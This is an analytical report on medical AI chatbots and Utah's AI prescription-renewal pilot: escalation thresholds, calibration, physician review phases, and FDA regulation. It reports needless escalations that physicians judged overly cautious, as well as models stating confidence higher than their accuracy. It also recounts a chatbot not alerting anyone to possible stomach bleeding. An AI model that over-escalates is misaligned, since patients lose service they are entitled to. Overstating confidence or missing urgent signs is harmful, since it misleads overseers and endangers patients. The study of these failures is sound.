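Live supervision requires one physician per chat, so it saves no physician time. Vedadi and colleagues describe designs that need less of it. Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan, excludes high-risk conversations, and a doctor rates each of its replies within 15 minutes and can take over. ASHABot answers questions from community health workers in India and sends those it cannot answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. Evidence on AMIE from more places may come from a study with the American company Included Health. *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) announced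 the study, and Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes it as under way.

### Selecting cases

In both AMIE studies, a physician was involved in every case. A service that lets AI finish some cases alone, as Utah's prescription renewal service does, needs a way to decide which cases go to a physician.

The simplest method is a list of red flags, such as chest pain with sweating or vomit that contains blood. If one comes up, the system refers the case to a human, whatever the model's assessment. Clinicians can read and correct the list, and auditors can test each rule. But the list covers only the dangers its writers thought of, and a long list flags many patients who have nothing serious. If each of 20 rules wrongly applies to 2% of these patients, independently of the others, about a third of them will trigger at least one.

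A second method has the model estimate the probability that its answer is right and escalates the case to a physician when that probability is low. AMIE already gives a probability for each diagnosis on its list. From these, researchers can calculate entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when the probability is spread evenly over many diagnoses. The method needs almost no extra computation, but it depends on the model giving lower probabilities to answers that are more likely to be wrong.

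Instead of asking the model, the service can run the same case several times and escalate if the answers differ. This catches errors that vary between runs but misses consistent ones. ChatGPT Health, for example, gave advice that was not urgent enough in 28 of 32 responses about one asthma attack. If each new run had the same chance of that error, all five runs in a set would make it about half the time, and the service would not escalate the case because the answers agreed. Five runs also measure rare errors poorly, since the smallest disagreement they can show is one in five.

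The last method uses a separate model to predict errors. Developers train it on past cases in which experts marked the AI's answer as right or wrong, and it learns which patients, complaints and kinds of answer tend to be associated with errors. It can therefore detect mistakes that the AI makes consistently and with high confidence. Finding enough errors to train it on is difficult. If 0.5% of answers are wrong, experts have to check 10,000 answers to find about 50 errors.

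### When a review is worth its cost

All of these methods except the list of red flags require a threshold. Suppose that a physician's review costs c, that an error reaching the patient does harm worth L, and that the AI's answer has a probability p of being wrong. Without a review, the expected harm is p × L. With a review that catches every error, the service pays c instead. It should therefore escalate when

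p × L > c

Dividing both sides by L gives the threshold:

p > c ÷ L

If a review costs $15 and an error does $3,000 of harm, the AI should handle a case alone only if the chance that its answer is wrong is at most 15 ÷ 3,000 = 0.005, or 0.5%.

The threshold for handing a case to a physician should vary with the harm an error could cause. If a missed heart attack counts as $3 million of harm, the threshold falls to 0.0005%, or one in 200,000. No confidence score can reliably distinguish a risk of one in 100,000 from a risk of one in 300,000. This is a good reason to use fixed rules for the most dangerous symptoms and probabilities for cases where an error would be less serious.

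The formula also assumes that the review catches every error. If h is the probability that the answer is still wrong after the review, the benefit is only (p − h) × L. With p at 2% and h at 1.6%, a review prevents $12 of harm on average but costs $15, so it isn't worthwhile even though p is four times the original threshold. In the g-AMIE study, the edits made the diagnosis worse more often than they improved it, which suggests that a review can add errors as well as miss them. A service should measure how well its reviewers do before it sets the threshold.

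### Confidence that does not match the error rate

The rule works only if p is accurate. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be correct.

Suppose a model assigns 99.8% confidence to its answer in each of 1,000 cases. The implied error probability of 0.2% is below the threshold, so the service escalates none of them. If the model is wrong in 2% of these cases, 20 patients receive a wrong answer, at a cost of $60,000. Reviewing all 1,000 cases would have cost $15,000. An underconfident model leads to too many escalations, and physicians spend their time on cases that would have gone well without them.

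The usual benchmark figure, the expected calibration error, can hide this. To calculate it, researchers group answers by stated confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. In the example, the gap is only 1.8 percentage points, which would look excellent in a benchmark table, yet the true error rate is ten times the stated one. To check a threshold of 0.5%, a hospital has to look at cases the model is sure about. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to read about 600 of them without finding an error.

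A hospital can correct an overconfident model's confidence scores if the model is still wrong less often when it is more confident. The hospital records how often the model was wrong at each confidence level and uses that error rate in place of the model's stated confidence. This does not work when confidence is unrelated to accuracy, because the corrected rate is then the same for every patient and the hospital can only escalate every case or none.

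AMIE's confidence in the Boston study appears to have been of this kind. Its first diagnosis matched the final one in 55 of 98 cases, and Brodeur and colleagues found no significant difference in the model's uncertainty between those chats and the other 43. AMIE became more confident as the chat went on in both groups, but its accuracy improved only in the chats where it ended up right. With so few chats, the comparison could have missed a modest relationship between confidence and accuracy, but a service would need a strong one to sort patients at a threshold of 0.5%.

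Models that answer questions about medical images have shown a similar weakness. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested three families of models with public parameters, InternVL3, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen3-VL, on three sets of such questions. Every model's average confidence was higher than its accuracy, and larger models were no better calibrated. The models were general-purpose and answered short benchmark questions, so the gap may differ in size for a commercial system in a clinic.

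Vedadi and colleagues asked the clinicians in their 2025 study how confident they were in their notes. The physicians tended to be overconfident, and their confidence did not predict how complete the raters found their assessments and plans. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants were less confident overall, and their confidence matched the ratings better. A service that relies on clinicians to consult a specialist when they feel unsure may therefore miss some cases that need one.

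### Missed cases, needless ones and the queue

Lowering the threshold for handing a case to a physician catches more of the patients who need one but also refers more patients who don't. The table shows this for an invented service with 1,000 chats a day, 20 of them with patients who need a physician. Each review takes five minutes and costs $15, and each missed case causes $3,000 of harm.

| How readily the system escalates | Needed escalations made | Missed | Needless escalations | Physician hours a day | Total cost a day |
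|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely | 12 | 8 | 20 | 2.7 | $24,480 |
| Sometimes | 17 | 3 | 98 | 9.6 | $10,725 |
| Often | 19 | 1 | 392 | 34 | $9,165 |
| Always | 20 | 0 | 980 | 83 | $15,000 |

The cheapest setting is "often", even though 95% of its escalations turn out to be needless. Going from "sometimes" to "often" adds 296 reviews and finds two more patients, or 0.7% of those reviewed, which is above the 0.5% threshold. Going from "often" to "always" adds 589 reviews and finds one more patient, or about 0.2%, which is below it. A manager who judged the system by its share of needless escalations would probably set too high a threshold for escalation. But the cheapest setting depends on the estimated harm from a missed case. If that harm were $2,000, "sometimes" would be cheapest.

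The calculation also assumes that physicians are available. The cheapest setting needs 34 hours of their time a day, more than four full-time physicians, and if the service has only two, patients will wait. Waiting times rise steeply as a physician approaches full capacity. When cases arrive at random and reviews vary in length, a standard approximation is:

average time until the review is finished = 1 ÷ (μ − λ)

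Here μ is the number of cases the physician can review per hour and λ is the number that arrive. At five minutes per review, μ is 12. If nine cases arrive per hour, patients get an answer in 20 minutes on average. If 11 arrive, it takes an hour. Two needless escalations an hour can triple the delay for a seriously ill patient.

The service can limit the harm by putting urgent cases first, so that possible bleeding goes ahead of a question about a rash. It can also send simpler cases to a nurse and keep the specialist for the rest. If the queue still gets too long, accepting fewer new chats is safer than raising the threshold, which would remove some patients who need a physician.

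### Facts the system never receives

One of the g-AMIE consultations shows a failure that no threshold can prevent. The actor played a 47-year-old woman with burning stomach pain who had vomited twice. g-AMIE asked about her pain, weight, medicines and family, but did not ask what the vomit looked like before summarising her answers. She mentioned that it seemed to contain coffee grounds, a sign of bleeding in the stomach, only when g-AMIE invited her to add anything it had missed. If she hadn't thought of it, the physician would have read a note about indigestion that left out this sign.

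Even after she mentioned it, g-AMIE did not alert anyone immediately. It told her that this could be a sign of something significant, asked whether she had other questions, and ended the chat by saying she would receive instructions by email. The reviewing physician later approved a message recommending an urgent examination of her stomach and added a warning to go to hospital if the vomiting returned. Delayed approval suits patients who can safely wait for the email. Taken literally, the ban on individual recommendations prevents the system from telling someone to go to an emergency department, so a service that uses it needs an exception for emergencies and a way to reach a human immediately.

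Confidence scores can't reveal a missing fact, because the model calculates them from what it has already heard. A patient who leaves out the one alarming symptom may look like a textbook case of something harmless. For such a patient:

chance of escalation = chance that the fact comes up × chance that the system reacts to it

Suppose the fact comes up in 64% of chats, the share of listed warning signs that g-AMIE covered, and the system reacts to it in 95% of those chats. It then escalates 61% of these patients. It would escalate 64% if it reacted every time the fact came up, but 95% if the fact came up in every chat. The 64% is only an illustration, since Vedadi and colleagues did not expect even a good clinician to ask about every sign on their lists.

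Developers can therefore gain more from better questions than from a better threshold. The system can ask a short set of fixed questions for each complaint, even when the model already favours a harmless diagnosis, and end with an open question, as g-AMIE did. Access to the patient's record would supply some facts that the patient forgets, although records can also be wrong, as they were for the Boston patients with the wrong reason listed for their visit. Google's newest version of AMIE also works by video and interprets both images and sound, so it might detect that a patient is short of breath, but its developers have so far reported results only from simulated consultations.

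Auditors can test for this weakness by having actors withhold one important fact until the system asks for it. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) describes a related multiple-choice test of whether a model's confidence remains accurate when clinical information is uncertain or none of the options is correct. In live use, a nurse could phone a random sample of patients whose cases the system did not escalate and take their histories again. Reading only the transcripts would miss any symptom that never came up.

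## Utah's AI prescription renewals

Unlike the AMIE studies, Utah's prescription renewal pilot should eventually let AI decide most cases without a physician. Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to ask an AI system from the company Doctronic to renew a prescription that a clinician wrote. The pilot runs in a regulatory sandbox, where a government suspends certain rules for a company for a limited time and under agreed conditions. Physicians review the AI's decisions less closely as the pilot proceeds, but difficult cases go to a physician at any stage. Outside clinicians have also begun to check the company's results.

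Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run the sandbox. In October 2025 the Office, the state's licensing division and Doctronic agreed on a 12-month pilot, which the Office can extend once by up to 12 months.

### From pill bottle to pharmacy

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is a signed contract despite its title, and it sets out each step of a renewal. The patient opens a free account, and an outside company verifies the patient's identity. The patient then uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old prescription label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches the verified identity. It also looks the patient up in Surescripts, a network with records of the prescriptions pharmacies have filled. If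 Surescripts has a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a physician.

The AI then interviews the patient. It confirms the drug, the dose and how the patient takes it, and asks what condition the drug treats and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and supplements, recent illnesses, and any laboratory tests the drug requires. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines. If it finds a renewal appropriate, it sends the patient's pharmacy a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, marked as coming from an AI system. The patient pays $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

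The AI may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It can renew drugs from a list of about 190, including birth control pills, blood thinners and treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by telehealth.

The AI gets nearly all its information from the patient, apart from the label and the pharmacy records. *When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription*, a JAMA Internal Medicine article by Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues (2026) quoted by Nonalgorithmic, found no evidence in the public materials that the system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. The article concludes that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." A patient who has forgotten last month's poor kidney test result can answer every question honestly and still receive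 a drug that is no longer safe.

### Three routes to a physician

Doctronic's software must automatically escalate a case if it is too complex, the information conflicts, or the patient's condition suggests a complication from the drug. The agreement refers to safety thresholds that Doctronic sets in advance, but does not include them. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can send any AI renewal to a Doctronic physician licensed in Utah.

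Escalation by pharmacists is valuable because it does not depend on the AI detecting its own mistakes. A pharmacist may remember the patient or notice another prescription that makes the renewal unwise. But a low rate of escalation would be hard to interpret, since it could mean that the renewals are sound or that pharmacists were too busy to question them.

If the software cannot identify the patient, match the name or read the prescription, it displays a message that it cannot help and gives an email address for technical support, but it does not automatically refer the patient to a physician. This prevents fraud, but a person with two pills left and a smudged label may get neither a renewal nor medical advice.

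### Review in three phases

The agreement moves the physician from in the loop to on the loop, and then close to the automated arrangement.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review | Measures that Doctronic tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives the renewal | AI approval rate, concordance with physicians, successful transmission to pharmacies |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | The same, plus escalations by patients and by pharmacists |
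| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and a yearly review | The same, plus patient satisfaction and time to renewal |

The agreement names these measures but sets no thresholds that Doctronic must meet to move to the next phase. The Office could therefore decide whether a concordance of 85% is a pass or a failure after seeing the figure.

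Later accounts of the first phase differ. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), like the agreement, describes physicians reviewing the first 250 patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes a review of the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class, and Nonalgorithmic also describes a separate count for each group of medicines. The agreement allows the Office's director to amend the protocol in writing, so the separate counts may reflect an amendment.

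The drug list has at least nine classes, so a count by class would require at least 2,250 reviews, rather than 250, before the whole list reached phase two. If blood thinners made up 4% of requests, the first 250 patients overall would include about ten people taking them, far too few to judge how the AI handles bleeding risk. With a separate count, a physician would have to approve each of the first 250 blood thinner renewals. At the pilot's average of 257 requests a month, reaching that number would take about two years, longer than the original pilot.

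Accounts of phase two also conflict. The agreement requires physicians to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases. If physicians find no harmful renewals in phase one, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.2% on the true rate of harmful renewals. Finding none in a full review of the next 1,000 patients would lower the bound to 0.24%, but finding none in a 10% sample would lower it only to about 0.9%. The Office could resolve the conflict by publishing the current protocol.

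### Waived rules and monthly reports

During the pilot, Utah will not enforce its rules on unlawful conduct, including acting without a licence, against renewals that follow the agreement. It will not discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, as long as the physician does not deal directly with the patient or another provider. A physician who takes over an escalated case and speaks to the patient remains subject to the usual rules. The state also exempts the AI from a telehealth provider's duty to create and keep medical records and make them available to the patient. Doctronic must log each decision for review, but the patient's usual doctor may have difficulty finding out what the AI asked.

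Federal law, privacy law and patients' right to sue remain in force. The Office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

In return, Doctronic reports to the Office every month. Each report must state how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. The reports also include complaints, observations from Doctronic's physicians and a random sample of conversations with personal details removed. Doctronic must report harm from a renewal only if it becomes aware of it. This limits the value of the safety figures, because a patient who goes to hospital with a bleeding ulcer has little reason to tell the company that renewed the prescription.

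About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, listed two monthly reports and no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had used a published risk scale to rate the cases in which physicians disagreed with the AI, and had rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside security testers had found potential vulnerabilities, but the Office considered harm to typical users unlikely. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because Doctronic was to measure most of them in later phases.

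The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since set stricter expectations for companies in the sandbox. Its *Regulatory Relief Process* calls for quarterly public reports that give the current phase, the results that justified each move to a new phase, and how often the AI and human reviewers disagree. Companies should compare that rate with how often human reviewers disagree with one another.

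### What the May figures measure

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the remaining 9%. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

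A second physician then reviewed the renewals the first had questioned. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

These percentages describe different groups of patients, so the table shows them as cases per 100 requests, assuming that the 69% applies to all escalations.

| Per 100 requests | By the first reviewer's standard | If either reviewer's approval is enough |
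|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, and physicians accepted it | 65.5 | 69.8 |
| AI recommended renewal, but the case needed a human | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| AI escalated, and the case needed a human | 19.3 | 19.3 |
| AI escalated unnecessarily | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| Share of cases needing a human that the AI escalated | 75% | 90% |

The AI therefore failed to escalate a quarter of the cases that needed a person by the first reviewer's standard, and a tenth by the more lenient one. Newspaper readers can't work out either rate from the "97% agreement" figure.

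The AI's sorting was still useful. The first reviewer agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. A program that approved every request would have matched the reviewer in about 74% of cases, because most people who ask for a renewal can safely have one.

The second review could raise concordance but not lower it, because the second physician saw only the renewals the first had questioned. Out of 100 recommended renewals, the first physician questioned nine, and the second agreed with three of those objections. Suppose the second physician had read all 100 and also questioned nine, including the same three. The other six would have been among the renewals the first physician accepted, so both physicians would have accepted only 85. Concordance would then be 85% if a renewal needs approval from both physicians, 91% if it needs approval from the first, and 97% if it needs approval from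 either.

According to slides that the State of Utah prepared for a professional board, reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is the right comparison, but it offers limited reassurance. In the example above, the two physicians agree on 88 of 100 renewals, but neither of them questioned 85 of those. They agree on only three of the 15 renewals that at least one of them questioned. An AI that matches this standard may be no better than one physician at spotting the cases that worry another.

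Doctronic's own physicians produced the May figures, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about black stools, a sign of bleeding, the reviewer would not know whether the patient had them. The reviewers were also checking a decision the AI had already made, so automation bias may have raised their agreement with it. The state could measure this effect by giving reviewers the same cases without the AI's decision.

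Concordance also gives every disagreement the same weight. A system that matches physicians 99% of the time but renews blood thinners for people who are bleeding is more dangerous than one that matches them 91% of the time and sometimes overlooks an overdue cholesterol test. If physicians habitually renew a drug that patients should have stopped, an AI that copies them will still score perfectly. The severity ratings help with the first problem, although Doctronic supplied those too. Addressing the second requires finding out what happened to the patients.

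Doctronic's proposal to the state also relied on how often its AI agreed with clinicians. It cites a study, co-written by the company's two chief executives, of 500 urgent care telehealth visits. The AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Those patients had new complaints, so the study did not test whether the AI can tell when a long-standing prescription has become unsafe.

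Doctronic's co-chief executive Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more requests. TechTarget reports that the Office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and was in no hurry to reduce it. Tuning could remove at most the 8.7 unnecessary escalations per 100 requests in the May figures. It could also lead the AI to approve some of the 19.3 requests per 100 that did need a physician, and the approval rate alone would not show whether this had happened.

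### Requests from January to September

Nonalgorithmic summarises a 22 October report by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the public radio station KUER, which obtained data that Doctronic had submitted to the state. Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. Physicians who reviewed renewals had safety concerns about 13 of them, and in those cases both reviewers disagreed with the AI.

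The AI thus completed fewer than 26% of requests, although it had recommended renewal in 72% of cases in May's results. The two figures may count different things, since many people probably drop out before the medical questions because their drug is not on the list, the photograph fails or they change their mind. The state should publish how many requests end at each step, because the value of the service depends partly on what happened to the other 1,700. If staff had to finish most of them, the AI saves less work than the 72% suggests, and if patients gave up, it improves access less.

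The AI completed fewer than 600 renewals. If all 13 disputed renewals were among them, they made up at least 2.2% of the total, close to the 3% that neither reviewer accepted in the May figures. Under phase one rules, a physician would have stopped such a renewal before the pharmacy received it, but in phase three nobody would.

For the same reason, Doctronic's statement that there have been no adverse events is little evidence of how safe the AI would be alone. During phase one, the AI and a physician decide jointly, so a clean record shows that the two together have caused no harm that the company knows of.

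Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking the figures for the state. The job is manageable and would take each volunteer about ten hours if they divided 600 renewals equally and spent ten minutes on each renewal. They would learn more if they also read some escalated and unfinished requests and had two people judge the same cases separately. The separate judgments would provide the human baseline that the Office wants from other companies.

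### What a monthly sample can find

Phase three relies on physicians reading 5–10% of renewals each month. Suppose the AI then renews 250 prescriptions a month, roughly the number of requests it now receives, and physicians review 10%, or 25. If a proportion p of renewals is harmful, the chance that the sample contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)²⁵

If one renewal in 1,000 is harmful, the chance is 2.5%. The table also covers two higher rates, the second of which is the minimum share of disputed renewals calculated above.

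| True rate of harmful renewals | Harmful renewals in a year | Chance that a month's sample contains one | Average number in a year's samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 2.5% | 0.3 |
| 1 in 100 | 30 | 22% | 3 |
| 2.2% | 66 | 43% | 6.6 |

Even at the highest rate, more than half of the monthly samples would contain no harmful renewal. Nine in ten affected patients would not be in any sample. The review could reveal a serious breakdown, but would do almost nothing to protect an individual patient and could easily miss a fault limited to one drug. These figures also assume that reviewers recognise every harmful renewal from the record.

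Doctronic could use the same hours better if physicians reviewed every renewal of the riskiest drugs and a smaller random share of the rest. It also plans to have an AI judge read all interactions. This could direct physicians to suspicious ones, but the judge would see only what the patient had told the AI.

Doctronic could use the renewals to follow up with patients. Most people on long-term medicine need another prescription within 90 days, and co-chief executive Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use is "off the charts". At each new request, the AI could ask whether the patient had been to hospital or stopped the drug since the last one. Patients who do not come back may have changed doctors or become seriously ill, so Doctronic would need to phone a sample of them.

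### The medical board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the Office and strongly recommended that it suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter. They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only once the service was live, more than two months after the parties signed it.

They argued on clinical grounds that a renewal requires a fresh judgement. A clinician may need to adjust the dose, check for side effects and new drug interactions, and consider whether the medicine still works. Without this review, patients could stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. Alan Smith, the board's chair, often finds that a patient's situation has changed after six months, and he notes that blood thinners become dangerous if the patient develops a stomach ulcer (The Philadelphia Inquirer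 (2026)).

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the Office and the licensing division replied that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician was approving every renewal. They added that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that the state had adopted many of their suggestions. They objected that the board had not made its recommendation in a public meeting, but invited it to examine concordance and escalation data and to comment on future pilots.

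The state's main answer is sound for phase one, when physicians made the final decision in the service that suspension would have removed. It does not address the objection to phase three, the reason for running the pilot. The board compared the AI with a careful clinician who reassesses the patient at every renewal, but gave no evidence of how often clinicians do this. Researchers could test both positions by sending the same requests to the AI and to ordinary clinics, then asking independent physicians to judge the decisions without knowing who made them.

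The dispute has already changed the pilot. Members of the medical and pharmacy boards publicly questioned some drugs on the list, and in May the Office proposed removing flecainide, a treatment for irregular heart rhythms. Experts who reviewed the list before launch had recommended removing several drugs, but flecainide stayed on it. Consulting the boards earlier might have exposed the problem before any patient could request the drug. The Office has since formed a joint working group with the medical board, according to Fierce Healthcare. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

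### Should the AI have to see the patient's record?

The Office examined the lack of medical records in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May. It acknowledges that a full record could contain test results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and notes about a doctor's decision to stop a drug, none of which Surescripts reliably shows. It considers three options:

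- Doctronic could renew a prescription only if it retrieved the patient's record or the patient accepted a free telehealth appointment with one of its clinicians.
- Doctronic would have to recommend one of these steps by the patient's second visit, but patients could decline both and give a reason.
- The pilot could continue unchanged.

The Office recommends the second. It argues that ordinary renewals often involve little information too. Covering clinicians approve requests from a queue after a brief look, telehealth companies serve patients whose records they don't have, and pharmacists in most states can supply an emergency refill based on the dispensing history. Patients who cannot get a renewal may also stop taking their medicine. The memorandum cites an estimate linking about 125,000 American deaths a year to failure to take medicines as prescribed.

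The Office concedes a weakness in the comparison. An emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may know them, while Doctronic's AI has only a text conversation. Long-term illness is also where past records matter most. The 125,000 deaths show that the problem is serious, but the pilot has not yet measured whether easier renewals would prevent any such deaths.

The Office also argues that mandatory records would add little safety, because the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the same memorandum proposes requiring recent laboratory values for two blood thinners, an antiplatelet drug and the diuretic chlorthalidone, all of which were on the list. Jaiswal and colleagues also name levothyroxine, for thyroid disease, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure, as listed drugs that require blood tests for safe use. The exclusions are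 evidently incomplete, which weakens the Office's argument.

The strictest option may have excluded fewer patients than the memorandum implies. The memorandum cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, but those patients could still have qualified by accepting a free telehealth appointment. The option would have excluded only people who had no retrievable record and also declined the appointment. A wait or a video call might be a real obstacle for some of them, and the proposed record of patients' reasons for declining would help show how many.

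Doctronic could test how much the records matter by running the AI's assessment twice for patients who share theirs, once with the record and once without it. A physician could then examine every case in which the decision changed. If adding the record changed 2 in 100 renewals to escalations, the Office would have a first estimate of what the AI misses among patients who decline to share their records. This would be better evidence than an argument about pharmacists' emergency refills, but the estimate would be rough because patients who decline may differ in health from those who share.

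For the riskiest drugs, the memorandum proposes fixed rules in place of the AI's judgement. Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban or rivaroxaban, or the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, the AI would have to ask about signs of bleeding, recent or planned procedures, and newly started painkillers that interact with these drugs. A yes to any of these questions would send the case to a physician. The first renewal would last 30 days, and the patient would have to see a physician around day 90. For long-term prednisone, a steroid, the first visit would be at day 60, with further visits every quarter. These rules would catch problems that a sample of 25 conversations would probably miss, if patients attend the visits.

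### Who answers for a mistake

The Office found that Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied any doctor–patient relationship and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The memorandum proposes deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the other two restrictions for AI renewals. State slides list revised terms among the improvements to the pilot. However, Nonalgorithmic reports that an article by Jaiswal and colleagues, published at the end of August, described terms that still denied the relationship, capped damages and required individual arbitration. Doctronic does carry malpractice insurance.

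Liability affects safety because a company that pays for its errors has a reason to look for them. When a physician wrongly renews a drug, the patient can complain about a named, licensed person, but in phase three responsibility could fall on Doctronic, the physician named on the prescription or the pharmacist. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a prescribing error injures someone. Mello also warned of scope creep, in which a vendor substantially changes an accepted system without the scrutiny the system first received. Doctronic already hopes to add injectable drugs once it has shown that the system is safe.

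Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, calls the state's approach flawed. According to TechTarget, he proposes a licensing framework with common standards for when an AI is ready to practise. This would stop each company from negotiating its own measures of success. Companies would still need monitoring after passing, because vendors can update their models.

### The newer pilots

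Utah has kept expanding the sandbox. Stevens (2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*) reports that the programme now includes acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. Bruce (2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*) reports that it includes pilots by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on. Health systems hold records that Doctronic's AI lacks. If these systems linked AI decisions to later test results and hospital visits, evaluators could study harm to patients instead of relying on agreement between reviewers.

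Legion's 12-month pilot renews prescriptions for mental health conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce justifies the pilot by citing a shortage of providers that leaves up to 500,000 residents without adequate care. Renewal interviews may be harder for these conditions, since a patient whose depression is returning may play down the symptoms or not recognise them.

Nolla's AI goes beyond renewals and can issue a first prescription for acne, though KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) notes that physicians must still review every case. With a renewal, a clinician has already made the diagnosis, but Nolla's AI has to determine whether the patient has acne. Its reviewers therefore need to check the diagnosis against the patient's skin, because a prescription can follow logically from the AI's notes and still treat the wrong condition.

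## The FDA's 2026 consultation on generative AI devices

Utah can waive its own rules on who may practise medicine, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell, and software can be a device. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper of 18 August 2026, invited advice on devices that use generative AI. The agency stressed that the paper changes no policy and leaves open whether its ideas would need new laws. The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Formal policy could take months or years, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The law firm notes that a similar FDA paper on AI in 2019 led to an action plan in 2021, and that key guidance came only years later.

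### Why approval before sale fits poorly

A manufacturer normally tells the FDA what a device is for, tests it on a representative sample of cases, and submits the results before selling it. This works for software that looks for one disease in one type of scan. A chatbot is much harder to test because 20 yes-or-no facts about a patient allow more than a million combinations, even with identical wording. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes a passage in which the FDA concedes that testing a representative sample of inputs and outputs may be impractical for such products.

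Testers can estimate an upper limit on the error rate from a random sample, without trying every combination. But the sample has to resemble the conversations patients will have, and nobody knows what those will be like before the product is on sale.

The result also applies to only one version of the model. Reviewing 3,000 conversations is enough to support a claim of fewer than one serious error in 1,000. At ten minutes each, that takes 500 hours, so a developer that updated its model every month would need 6,000 hours of review a year. The FDA already has a partial remedy, the predetermined change control plan, which lets a manufacturer describe changes in advance and then make them without a new submission. However, many manufacturers build on another company's language model, which that company may change without asking them. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory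 Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA asked how manufacturers should detect such changes.

### What the FDA is considering

The FDA proposes to judge risk on two scales. One measures how independently the software acts, which ranges from giving information to directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision and acting alone. The other measures how much harm a wrong output could do. In two of the agency's examples, reported in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries little risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital carries a lot, although both are only advice. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make such advice less directive. The FDA would also count needless escalation as a harm, so a chatbot could not pass by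 sending everyone to the emergency department.

Before sale, a device would first undergo standardised tests of its knowledge, safety and reliability, in the configuration that customers will use. The manufacturer would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, with options including old patient records, silent deployment, actors playing patients and, for some devices, a prospective study. An AI judge could grade the answers if it were independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer. Where no single answer is correct, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of clinicians or a median clinician.

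The agency also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, strongly favours this, because a study before sale tests only one fixed version and monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. The change would also save its clients money. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that the FDA has offered similar flexibility for other devices but has been reluctant to grant it in practice.

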